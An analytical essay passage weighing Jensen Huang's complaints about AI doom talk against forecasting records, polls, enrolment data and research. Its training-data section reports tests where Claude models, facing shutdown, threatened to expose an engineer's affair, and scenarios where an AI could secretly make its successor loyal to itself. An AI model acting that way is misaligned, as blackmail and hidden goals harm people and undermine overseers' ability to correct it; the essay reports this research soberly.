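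The dates count against the second claim. According to Huxiu, the share of American medical graduates applying for radiology was between 5 and 7 per cent from 1991 to the early 2000s, and fell to a 25-year low of 3.8 per cent in 2015, the year before Hinton spoke. American students apply for training in September, so the first he could have deterred were those applying in September 2017. After a general year starting in 2018 and four years of radiology, they would have qualified in 2023, so he cannot have caused any shortage before then.

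Hinton probably isn't responsible for much of the shortage since then, either. The National Resident Matching Program, which assigns American medical graduates to training posts, has reported nearly full radiology classes in most years since 2018. When every place is filled, discouraging some students changes who becomes a radiologist but not how many do. The number of places depends largely on money, and Congress capped Medicare's funding for such training in 1997 and did not add to it until 2021. This cap and the growth in scanning explain the shortage better than Hinton's forecast does. The forecast may still have deprived the field of some good applicants, and some students of a career they would have liked.

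### Ninety per cent of the code

On 10 March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions. Huang gave the time frame as 6 to 12 months, which is more lenient than Amodei's original forecast.

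Amodei's three to six months ended in September 2025. He had not said whose code he meant, but if he meant everybody's, which is the natural reading, he was wrong. A study published in *Science* estimated that AI wrote about 30 per cent of the new Python functions that American programmers posted on the code-sharing site GitHub at the end of 2024. In April 2025 the chief executives of Google and Microsoft put the share of code written by AI at their own companies at around 30 per cent. Nothing suggests that the share across the industry tripled in the next five months.

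Amodei said in October 2025, however, that the forecast had already come true at Anthropic itself and at some of its customers. A securities filing provides firmer evidence, because a company can face legal action for misleading investors. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on the filing, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Even if Anthropic did not reach that level until September, it did so 18 months after the forecast, instead of six.

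The forecast was false for software as a whole, but according to the filing it came true about a year late at the company that made it. A manager who hired or fired people because of the deadline would have made a mistake, though a less serious one than concluding that AI would never write most of a large company's software. Huang called the prediction wrong on 14 September 2026, and Anthropic reported passing 90 per cent that same month.

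Huang's better objection is that people mistake a forecast about who will type the code for a forecast of unemployment. He told the Special Competitive Studies Project that the world needs far more code than people have ever written, so programmers with AI will write more of it and stay in demand. Ma cites data from the hiring site Indeed showing rising demand for software engineers. But rising demand does not disprove a forecast about who will type the code, and Huang's own argument assumes that AI will do much of the typing.

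### Half of entry-level jobs

Huang's version of the jobs forecast contains a larger error. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years, which means between May 2026 and May 2030. Huang gave the period as six to nine months, which would have ended by February 2026, before Amodei's earliest date. Huang may have confused this forecast with the one about code, which had a shorter deadline.

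Huang also mentioned a prediction that half of white-collar work would disappear "next year", according to the Chinese versions. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said in June 2025 that AI would replace half of America's white-collar workers, but he gave no date. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said in February 2026 that AI would automate most white-collar *tasks* in 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027. People can keep their jobs when their tasks change, as radiologists have.

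The evidence so far makes Amodei's forecast look too high. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford University used American payroll records to show that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. That decline would have to speed up a lot to reach a half by 2030. Yale University's Budget Lab found no clear disruption from AI in the labour market as a whole that autumn. But AI agents are much more capable than they were in 2025, and the forecast has not failed, because it has more than three years to run.

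Amodei's prediction may also never be clearly proven wrong. He said that AI "could" have this effect, so if it doesn't, he can say he was describing a possibility. Huang's request for a record of predictions would be more useful if he also demanded that forecasters attach probabilities to them.

### Models too dangerous to release

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue almost any text it was given. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called this decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right, but headlines described the model as "too dangerous to release". OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei was a senior researcher at the company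 and co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

OpenAI was more cautious than it needed to be, and critics at the time accused it of seeking publicity. But taking a precaution is different from making a prediction, and a homeowner who buys fire insurance isn't proved wrong if her house never burns. OpenAI also worried about spam and forgery, which later models did make easier.

The claim about Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024 for anyone to download, is harder to trace. No prominent person or organisation seems to have said that this model was too dangerous. People did object to Meta's general policy of releasing its models. Protesters gathered outside its San Francisco office in September 2023, after the release of Llama 2, and Hinton has compared publishing the largest models to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop. These critics argue that a company can never recall a model once people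 have copied it, so it should stop before it publishes a dangerous one. Meta tested whether the largest Llama 3 model helped volunteers to plan cyberattacks or attacks with chemical and biological weapons, and found no significant benefit. If anyone did call Llama 3 too dangerous, they were probably wrong, but that is little evidence of whether a much more capable model would be safe to release.

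### Forecasts that were too cautious

Of Huang's six items, one failed clearly, one failed for the industry but came true late at one company, one is still open, one was a precaution, and two have no clear author. A more basic weakness is that he chose only predictions that overestimated how much AI would do and how soon. A fair judgment of forecasters would also count the predictions that underestimated AI.

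The writer Benjamin Todd tried to score 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had expected AI to solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. By September models had solved 94 per cent.

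Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on the dangers of AI, so he may be inclined to see fast progress. But forecasters in earlier contests also underestimated AI. In August 2021 they expected the best model to score about 13 per cent on a test of competition mathematics by June 2022, and it scored 50 per cent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert expected it in 2030, but AI reached that standard in July 2025.

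Todd's finding about company leaders partly supports Huang, since Amodei is one of them and his prediction about code was too early. But the finding supports a modest correction to the leaders' dates, while forecasts of slow progress need a much larger one. The larger correction matters for the extinction debate because the most sceptical forecasters drew much of their confidence from the belief that society would have a long time to adapt.

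People have tended to underestimate what AI will be able to do, as forecasters of mathematics scores did, and to overestimate how quickly hospitals and employers will change because of it, as Hinton did. A forecast of catastrophe depends on both AI's capabilities and the pace of its adoption. Slow adoption would delay the dangers that come from people handing over control, such as letting AI run a power grid. It would do little to delay an AI that gains access to computers by hacking, because that doesn't require the owners to adopt it.

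### Huang's own forecasts

Huang has admitted to being wrong in public. Fridman asked whether money, power and fame had made such admissions harder, and *From Jensen Huang* quotes him as answering that "when I'm wrong, pretty much everybody sees it".

His best-known reversal concerns quantum computers, which use quantum physics to solve problems that ordinary computers can't. In January 2025 he told analysts that 15 years would be early for "very useful" ones, that 30 would be late, and that many people would believe 20. Shares in several companies that make them fell by around 40 per cent the next day. In March he invited the heads of such companies to an Nvidia event and joked that he was the first chief executive to ask his guests to explain why he was wrong. In June he said in Paris that quantum computing had reached an inflection point and would solve some interesting problems in the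 coming years. The two statements don't quite conflict, since solving "some interesting problems" is a weaker claim than being "very useful", and nobody can check the first forecast before 2040. But he had given a 15-year range with some confidence and became much more optimistic within five months.

Some of Huang's other forecasts are easier to judge. In January 2017 Huang and Audi promised to put highly automated cars on the road by 2020, but Audi sold none that could drive without supervision. In November 2023 he predicted that AI would be fairly competitive with people within five years. He now says that AGI has arrived, so by his own standard he was too cautious. In January 2025 he said the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics was just around the corner, and a year later he said it was "nearly here" (Goldman, 2026, *A year ago, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the 'ChatGPT moment' for robotics*).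 He had not said what would count as such a moment, so the date can slip for years without proving him wrong.

One of Huang's own forecasts is awkward for his complaint about frightened students. At a summit in Dubai in February 2024, he said that the usual advice to teach children computer science was almost exactly wrong. He argued that Nvidia's job was to make computers that nobody would have to program, so young people should learn fields such as biology, farming or manufacturing instead. In 2026 he says it is harmful to put graduates off software engineering. His tone in Dubai was hopeful, unlike Hinton's blunt remarks in Toronto, but a student might have drawn the same lesson from both.

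Not all of Huang's critics think he is a bad forecaster. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the extinction risk very seriously, writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang makes self-serving arguments but has not usually made "absurd predictions". The commentary on Huxiu gives a reason to trust Huang more than the people he criticises. He has to order chip-making capacity and memory years ahead based on his forecasts, and Nvidia loses money if he is wrong, whereas Hinton faced no penalty for his remark about radiologists.

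That is a good reason to listen to Huang on demand for chips. In September he told Klein that supply would eventually outrun demand, but not in the next two or three years, according to Wallstreetcn, and he has billions of dollars at stake on that forecast. The argument does not extend to his "0% chance" of the end of the world by 2030, the focus of *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026), because Nvidia places no order that would lose money if that figure were too low. The same argument applies to Amodei, who has to buy computing power for Anthropic years before he knows what its models will earn.

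### From missed job forecasts to extinction

Huang can fairly say that a poor record should lower one's trust in a forecaster, but how far it should lower one's estimate of the danger is a separate question. Suppose a reader would put the risk at 0.4 per cent on her own, and an expert puts it at 10 per cent. She thinks he is equally likely to be a good forecaster, who gets 80 per cent of such questions right, or a bad one, who gets 20 per cent right. She therefore gives his estimate and her own equal weight, and arrives at 5.2 per cent.

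Then one of his forecasts fails. A bad forecaster is four times as likely to miss as a good one, so the chance that he is good drops from 50 to 20 per cent, and her estimate drops to 2.3 per cent. After four misses she ignores him almost completely, and her estimate is back at about 0.4 per cent. The numbers are invented, but in general, discrediting an expert returns people to what they would have believed without him. Their estimate doesn't fall to zero, because a bad forecaster's warning is not evidence of safety.

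The argument from this example also assumes that a wrong prediction about jobs is as informative as a wrong prediction about catastrophe would be. Hinton was wrong about how hospitals work, a subject on which he had no special knowledge. His fear of losing control of AI rests partly on how neural networks learn, which he knows very well, and partly on how companies and governments would respond, which he does not. His error about radiology is a reason to discount his views on companies and governments more than his views on neural networks. Anyone who reached a high estimate of the risk through an argument like Carlsmith's, without relying on Hinton or Amodei, has no reason to change it because one of them was wrong about jobs.

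Huang could have cited a more relevant failed prediction. In 1999 Yudkowsky, then about 20, argued that nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules, would probably arrive by 2010 and by default lead to human extinction. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, cited this in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) as a reason to give Yudkowsky's current views less weight. It was a dated forecast of extinction by one of the most influential people now making such forecasts about AI. It should count against him, although he has since disowned much of what he wrote at that age.

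Others who warn about AI have made better predictions, and "horrible" does not describe Kokotajlo's record. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the near future. He predicted that people would routinely talk to chatbots and that the United States would limit exports of advanced chips. He also got plenty wrong, but few people who expected little from AI wrote anything as accurate.

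Because humans are still here, every past forecast of our extinction has either failed or not yet fallen due. This would be so however well the forecasters judged the risk, so the lack of successful forecasts is no evidence against them. A failed forecast is some evidence against a forecaster who was confident, such as someone who was sure the world would end in 2010. But a person who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance in the next decade also gives survival a 90 per cent chance. If a reader thought that forecast and a forecast of zero equally likely to be right, a decade of survival should lower her confidence in the first only to 47 per cent and raise her confidence in the second to 53.

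A predicted disaster may also not happen because people acted on the warning. Many computers would have misread the date in 2000, so programmers spent years repairing old software beforehand, and the trouble that followed was minor. People who overlooked the repairs could conclude that the alarm was foolish. But anyone whose prediction failed can claim that the warning prevented the disaster, so the claim should count only where somebody can identify the preventive work.

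In July, Huang asked policymakers not to restrict AI over scenarios that have not materialised, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). That is reasonable for job losses, which governments can observe as they happen and partly remedy afterwards. For extinction, it would mean waiting until no policy is possible. Governments can instead ask both those who warn and those who reassure for dated forecasts of earlier steps, such as whether agents will evade monitoring outside a test, how much of a lab's research AI will do by a given month, or how often developers will fail to remove an unwanted goal. People would still be alive to check these forecasts, which would give Huang a fairer list of predictions to judge.

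## Whether frightening talk about AI does harm

Huang's complaint about harm does not depend on whether the forecasts are right. In September he told Klein that being an alarmist doesn't mean "you're doing a social good", as Scribner reported. He says that fear does damage in three main ways. It deters people from investing in making AI safer, keeps workers, companies and students away from the technology, and distracts everyone from real problems. Landymore, in *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI*, also quotes him as saying that "doomer messages" lead to policy, but whether that is a harm depends on the policy.

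Fear of a technology has led to deaths before. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany closed nuclear power stations early and burned more coal instead. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. Huang's claims about AI need the same kind of evidence, showing that fear led to a decision, that the decision changed what people did, and that the change caused avoidable harm.

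### Investment

In his sentence about investment, which TechSpot quotes in full, Huang mentions AI that is "safer, more functional, more productive, and more useful", so he seems to mean investment in AI generally, with safety as one of the benefits. If he is right, spending on AI should be lower than it would have been without the warnings, and some of the missing money would have made AI safer.

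Total spending has grown while the warnings have spread. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, and early in 2026 they announced plans to spend roughly $650 billion that year. Nvidia's data-centre sales more than doubled in a year.

Judging by Huang's own account of the market, spending probably would not have grown faster without the warnings, though nobody can observe this directly. In May he said that the processors Nvidia sold four or five years ago were "rising in price faster than good wine", according to a Milken Institute transcript (2026). When buyers bid up the price of old chips, the industry is short of chips, not willing investors. If one investor is frightened away, another buyer takes the chips and total spending hardly changes.

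Local opposition to data centres could hold investment back, but it seems to have little to do with fear of extinction. In a Politico poll, 37 per cent of respondents supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 per cent if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12 per cent if it added $50. Asked for their biggest concern, 29 per cent chose electricity costs, 24 per cent blackouts and 21 per cent job losses, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*.

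Spending on safety research is tiny by comparison, and nobody publishes a reliable total. Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical safety research in February 2025. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the British government's AI Security Institute, started with £15 million that July and had £27 million by February 2026. The labs also pay for safety research but do not report the cost separately. If the world spent $1 billion on it in 2025, which may well be too high, that would be 0.25 per cent of what the four technology companies invested.

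This money has mostly come from people who are afraid. Open Philanthropy began to fund the field because it took the risk of catastrophe seriously, and a donor who agreed with Huang that there was no risk would have had little reason to. Fear may therefore have increased spending on safety, and perhaps on AI as a whole. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to speed up AGI, because he got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind find funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. If so, Yudkowsky would consider that a harm, but it is the opposite of the harm Huang describes.

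Huang's best reply is that ordinary commercial investment makes AI safer by making it more reliable, so separate figures for safety research miss most of the benefit. Whether this is right depends on how much of safety comes from better performance. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* criticises him for not showing how more money would make AI safer. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into political groups to spread pro-AI messages before the 2026 midterm elections. That spending makes it harder to believe that 90 per cent of the messaging is about the end of the world.

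### Workers and companies

In July Huang told Axios that scaring workers and companies away from AI was a greater danger than the ones people warn about. If the warnings were scaring many people away, they would probably take up AI slowly, or use it less as they became more worried.

Americans are instead using AI more. The share who used it every day in their personal lives rose from 14 per cent in April 2025 to 21 per cent in November, and the share who never used it fell from 51 to 38 per cent, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). At work, daily use rose from 15 to 23 per cent over the same months, and the share who never used it fell from 58 to 45 per cent. Companies are also buying AI, as the growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue shows.

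Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that opinion of AI got worse as use increased. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) similarly found that about a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, but that more adults expect AI to affect them badly than well. Many people evidently use AI despite distrusting it.

These figures don't rule out a smaller effect, since use might have risen faster if nobody had been afraid. To detect that, researchers would have to compare people who had heard a lot about extinction with otherwise similar people who had not. They would also have to separate fear of extinction from other reasons to avoid a chatbot, such as wrong answers, worries about privacy or having no need for one.

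Polls from before and after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 offer a rough test of how much the warnings changed public opinion. Later that month, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults. They found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In February, 63 per cent had said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*), and in May, 71 per cent had said it was moving too fast (YouGov, 2026).

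The polls are hard to compare because their questions differed. In Pew's survey, for example, 16 per cent answered "not sure". Of the people who gave an opinion in February, 75 per cent thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 65 per cent in September. The September alarm therefore did not visibly increase a worry that most Americans already had, but a question about speed may be too blunt to detect a new fear of extinction.

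Interviews suggest what people have in mind when they answer. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota. His main concern was that he and others would lose their jobs, and he pictured self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 all day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, saying that people "relate to that". Huang would be right to notice the film, but Theusch was more concerned about his job, and he did not get the idea of a driverless truck from *The Terminator*.

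### Students

According to Ma, Huang told the Special Competitive Studies Project that persuading graduates not to become software engineers would be "hurtful" if America turned out to need more of them than ever. He told Klein that talk of doom could even scare young people away from college.

Fewer students are in fact studying computer science. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026). Over two years, undergraduate programmes lost 18 per cent of their students and graduate programmes 27 per cent. The undergraduate figures imply a fall of about 7 per cent in the first year, so the decline is speeding up.

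Fear of extinction explains this pattern poorly. A student who expects the world to end in 2030 has no reason to prefer nursing to computing, since neither degree would be useful to her. Such fear should reduce enrolment in every subject, yet total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, which also counts against Huang's claim about college in general. Expecting AI to take programmers' jobs, however, is a good reason to choose nursing. Some students may avoid computing because they don't want to help build something dangerous, but others choose it to make AI safer, and nobody has shown which group is larger.

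The dates do not fit well either. Many prominent researchers signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in May 2023, when computing was still one of the fastest-growing fields in higher education. Coxon resigned after most students had already enrolled for autumn 2026. Amodei's May 2025 forecast about entry-level jobs fits better.

Even talk of job losses may matter less than the losses themselves. The Stanford payroll study found that young people in the occupations most exposed to AI were already finding less work by 2025, and a student can learn that from an older friend who has sent out 200 applications. Graduate programmes face a separate problem because they rely heavily on students from abroad, and the Trump administration has made student visas harder to get.

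In a Quinnipiac poll, seven in ten Americans said AI would reduce the number of jobs, and Generation Z was the most pessimistic. A CBS News (2026) poll in May also found that most people of every age expected losses, but younger people were somewhat less likely to expect them. The polls conflict on whether young people are unusually pessimistic, so neither is a firm basis for explaining what students do. Researchers could learn more by asking people who decided against computing why they did, as others did with medical students and radiology.

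Huang rejects forecasts of extinction and of job losses together, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. Only the forecast about jobs gives students a reason to choose a different field. If that forecast proves wrong and America runs short of programmers, Huang will have a fair complaint against the people who made it, but not against those who warned only about extinction.

### Distraction

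When Altman and Amodei warned the United Nations in September about AI's risks to humanity, Huang called such fears a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*). Critics of the AI industry had been saying this for years. In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI already posed risks. A British House of Lords committee said that exaggerated fears about humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, although it did not rule out a catastrophe (*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*).

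Some of these critics think talk of extinction helps technology companies by drawing attention away from biased software and other harms their products already cause. Huang also considers such talk unhelpful, but he doesn't share the critics' aim of focusing on present harms, since he also rejects many warnings about AI's effect on jobs, which they count among the real problems.

The claim is testable because it predicts that people who hear about extinction will care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

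Hoes and Gilardi showed each participant five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*. One group read only about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

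The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was both more capable of causing and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

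One result favours the critics, but it may be due to chance. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all of them were false, one would expect three or four to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold (*p* = 0.051). The larger third experiment, designed partly to repeat the earlier ones, found a small change in the opposite direction that could easily have been chance.

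This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of exposure, because participants read the headlines once and answered soon afterwards. They also took part in 2024, before staff at the leading labs were going on national television and giving dates for the end of humanity. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since.

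Another objection is that people's ratings of dangers don't measure how institutions divide their time and money. A person can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, and a foundation can't spend the same money on research into both AI takeover and biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as people, accepts that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

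Talk of existential risk may therefore distract institutions even though it doesn't distract readers. To show this, someone would have to find money or staff that moved from present harms to existential risk, rather than new money that the fear attracted. Among the public, the two concerns seem to go together. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Gilardi similarly says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

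### Stories as training data

Frightening talk about AI may also make AI models behave worse, a harm Huang does not mention. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant. The pretraining text includes plot summaries of *2001*, online arguments about AI takeover and technical papers on models that deceive their makers. If most of the AIs in it behave badly, a model that is told it is an AI might predict that it will behave badly too, and then do so.

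Anthropic came to suspect something like this after its Claude models did badly in a 2025 test. In one scenario, an AI agent reads a company's emails and learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The models often threatened to expose him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such conduct. They concluded that the main cause was safety training made up mostly of ordinary chats, which left a model acting as an agent to fall back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining and treat the test as the opening of a dramatic story. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

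To change what the models expected of AIs, the researchers trained them on two kinds of text written by other models. One kind discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The other was fiction about AIs that behave admirably, often in ordinary situations such as a difficult conversation. After training on a large set of both, the models' rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories did not target blackmail.

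Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned its bad expectations from science fiction. The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) makes a slightly stronger claim. The experiments show that good stories help, which doesn't prove that bad stories caused the problem. To test that, Anthropic would have had to train a model without the science fiction.

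Another experiment used conversations instead of stories. In these, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. A small set of these conversations cut the average rate of misconduct across three tests from 22 per cent to nearly zero. Most of this work used two of Anthropic's older and smaller models, and the researchers say they don't know exactly what made the stories effective.

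Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the cause more directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied only the material about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed, including passages on villains such as HAL. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and works of science fiction, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's artificial documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

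The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the AI's own. The table gives the share of bad choices. The artificial documents covered the situations in the "familiar" questions but not those in the "new" ones. The last column gives results on the familiar questions after the researchers had also trained the models as assistants and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

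| Pretraining text | Familiar questions | New questions | Familiar questions, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

What models read about AI clearly affected their choices, but the results give only mixed support to the idea that frightening text is dangerous. Adding documents about bad AIs raised the share of bad choices by only six points on familiar questions and not at all on new ones. The model trained on those documents made bad choices 51 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, so the result does not show a preference for bad choices. After assistant training, it made fewer bad choices than the model that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues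 suggest that a model that has seen plenty of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

Timing also mattered. When the researchers added the documents about bad AIs only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining, the share of bad choices on familiar questions rose to 74 per cent, and was still 43 per cent after assistant training. Developers would have reason to keep such text out of the final stage of pretraining.

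Fiction helped less than Anthropic's results might suggest. In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues used public-domain novels rewritten to include virtuous AI characters, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a happy and steadfast AI companion. These worked much less well than the short, direct documents. Stories spend many words on scenery and plot, and these had little in common with the test. Anthropic's stories, by contrast, explained their characters' reasons at length, and its best results came from combining them with documents about the constitution.

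The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, far fewer than the leading systems have. They answered multiple-choice questions and did not act as agents, and their assistant training was simpler than what the labs use. The filter also removed both the science fiction Huang objects to and sober warnings, so the experiment can't separate their effects. An essay that explains how an AI might deceive its makers could teach a model as much about deception as a film does.

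If the effect holds in larger models, developers have a reason to choose their training data carefully, but that is little reason for writers to keep quiet. Removing most discussion of AI left the share of bad choices at 31 per cent, while adding good examples brought it down to 9 per cent. Many of those examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so writing them required thinking about what an AI might do wrong.

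### What silence would cost

Both of these projects owe something to the talk that Huang considers harmful. Tice and colleagues write that their paper would not exist without several essays on how AI could go wrong, including one by Carlsmith. Hubinger, who worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, has warned of extinction. The field has also grown as alarm about AI has spread. Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who tracks it, estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, though more capable models would have attracted some of them even without the warnings.

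Warnings of extinction may also be less effective than their supporters hope. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. It argues that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Trippenbach works for a foundation that wants the public to be more engaged with AI's risks, so he had no obvious motive to understate the effect of such warnings. If the paper is right, extinction talk probably does less good than its supporters think and less harm than Huang thinks, at least among the general public.

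Huang's word "hurtful" most naturally describes distress. A teenager who lies awake because she expects to die before she is 25 is worse off, even if she goes to college and uses AI every day. Figures on investment, adoption and enrolment would not show this harm. Such distress is a good reason to avoid exaggeration and to say how uncertain the forecasts are. But it is not a reason to withhold warnings, just as doctors do not withhold a diagnosis because it will upset the patient, particularly if there is still time to treat the disease.

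How much distress a warning justifies depends on how likely the danger is and whether anyone can act on it. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) responds to the *Nature* editorial, and its title suggests the usual argument that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people should discuss it seriously. The weakness of this argument is that anyone can invent a terrible enough outcome and demand attention for it. It works better for a danger that many researchers in the field have thought about and consider possible than for one a single writer has imagined.

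Huang's own advice also depends on people speaking openly. Ruberry reports that he told Klein "we have to shut the labs down" if they insist they can't control their products. A government could follow that advice only if it learned that a lab had lost control, and the lab's employees would be the most likely to know. Some of them would hesitate to say so if they expected the industry to call them irresponsible and their warning science fiction.

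## Huang's alternative: safety as engineering

At the G20 event in September, Huang said that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm", not "hypothetical, theoretical harm". Hong reports that he then compared AI with cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. He wants several independent auditors to check the frontier labs, and he wants companies to move fast, but no faster than they should. He regards even runaway AI agents as an engineering problem that software developers can address, according to ABC News' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026).

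This approach gives people something to do. The commentary on Huxiu remarks that a worried researcher writes a blog post, whereas a worried engineer files a bug report. A bug report describes a reproducible fault, and anyone can rerun the test after the repair. Nobody can reproduce or retest a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Huang also explained the labs' recent troubles generously, saying that they were turning from research institutes into engineering organisations and that the change was bound to be bumpy.

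### What made cars safer

American roads have the longest useful record. The table gives rounded figures from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator.

| Year | Deaths | Miles driven | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,000 | 55 billion | 24.1 |
| 1961 | 36,000 | 738 billion | 4.9 |
| 1966 | 51,000 | 926 billion | 5.5 |
| 2014 | 33,000 | 3.0 trillion | 1.1 |
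| 2024 | 39,000 | 3.3 trillion | 1.2 |

These figures give some support to engineers over lawmakers, but they don't separate the work of carmakers from that of governments. Before 1966 the federal government set no general safety standards for new cars, yet the death rate fell by a little over 3 per cent a year between 1921 and 1966, about the same pace as from then until 2014. During the earlier period, however, states licensed drivers, and governments built better roads and put up traffic lights. Progress had also stopped by the early 1960s, and the death rate rose by 12 per cent in the five years to 1966.

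In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the American lawyer Ralph Nader accused carmakers of neglecting dangers they knew about. The next year Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which empowered a federal agency to set standards for new cars and required manufacturers to tell owners about defects. By then crashes had killed about 1.5 million Americans, so a government that waits for actual harm before regulating may allow a great deal of it.

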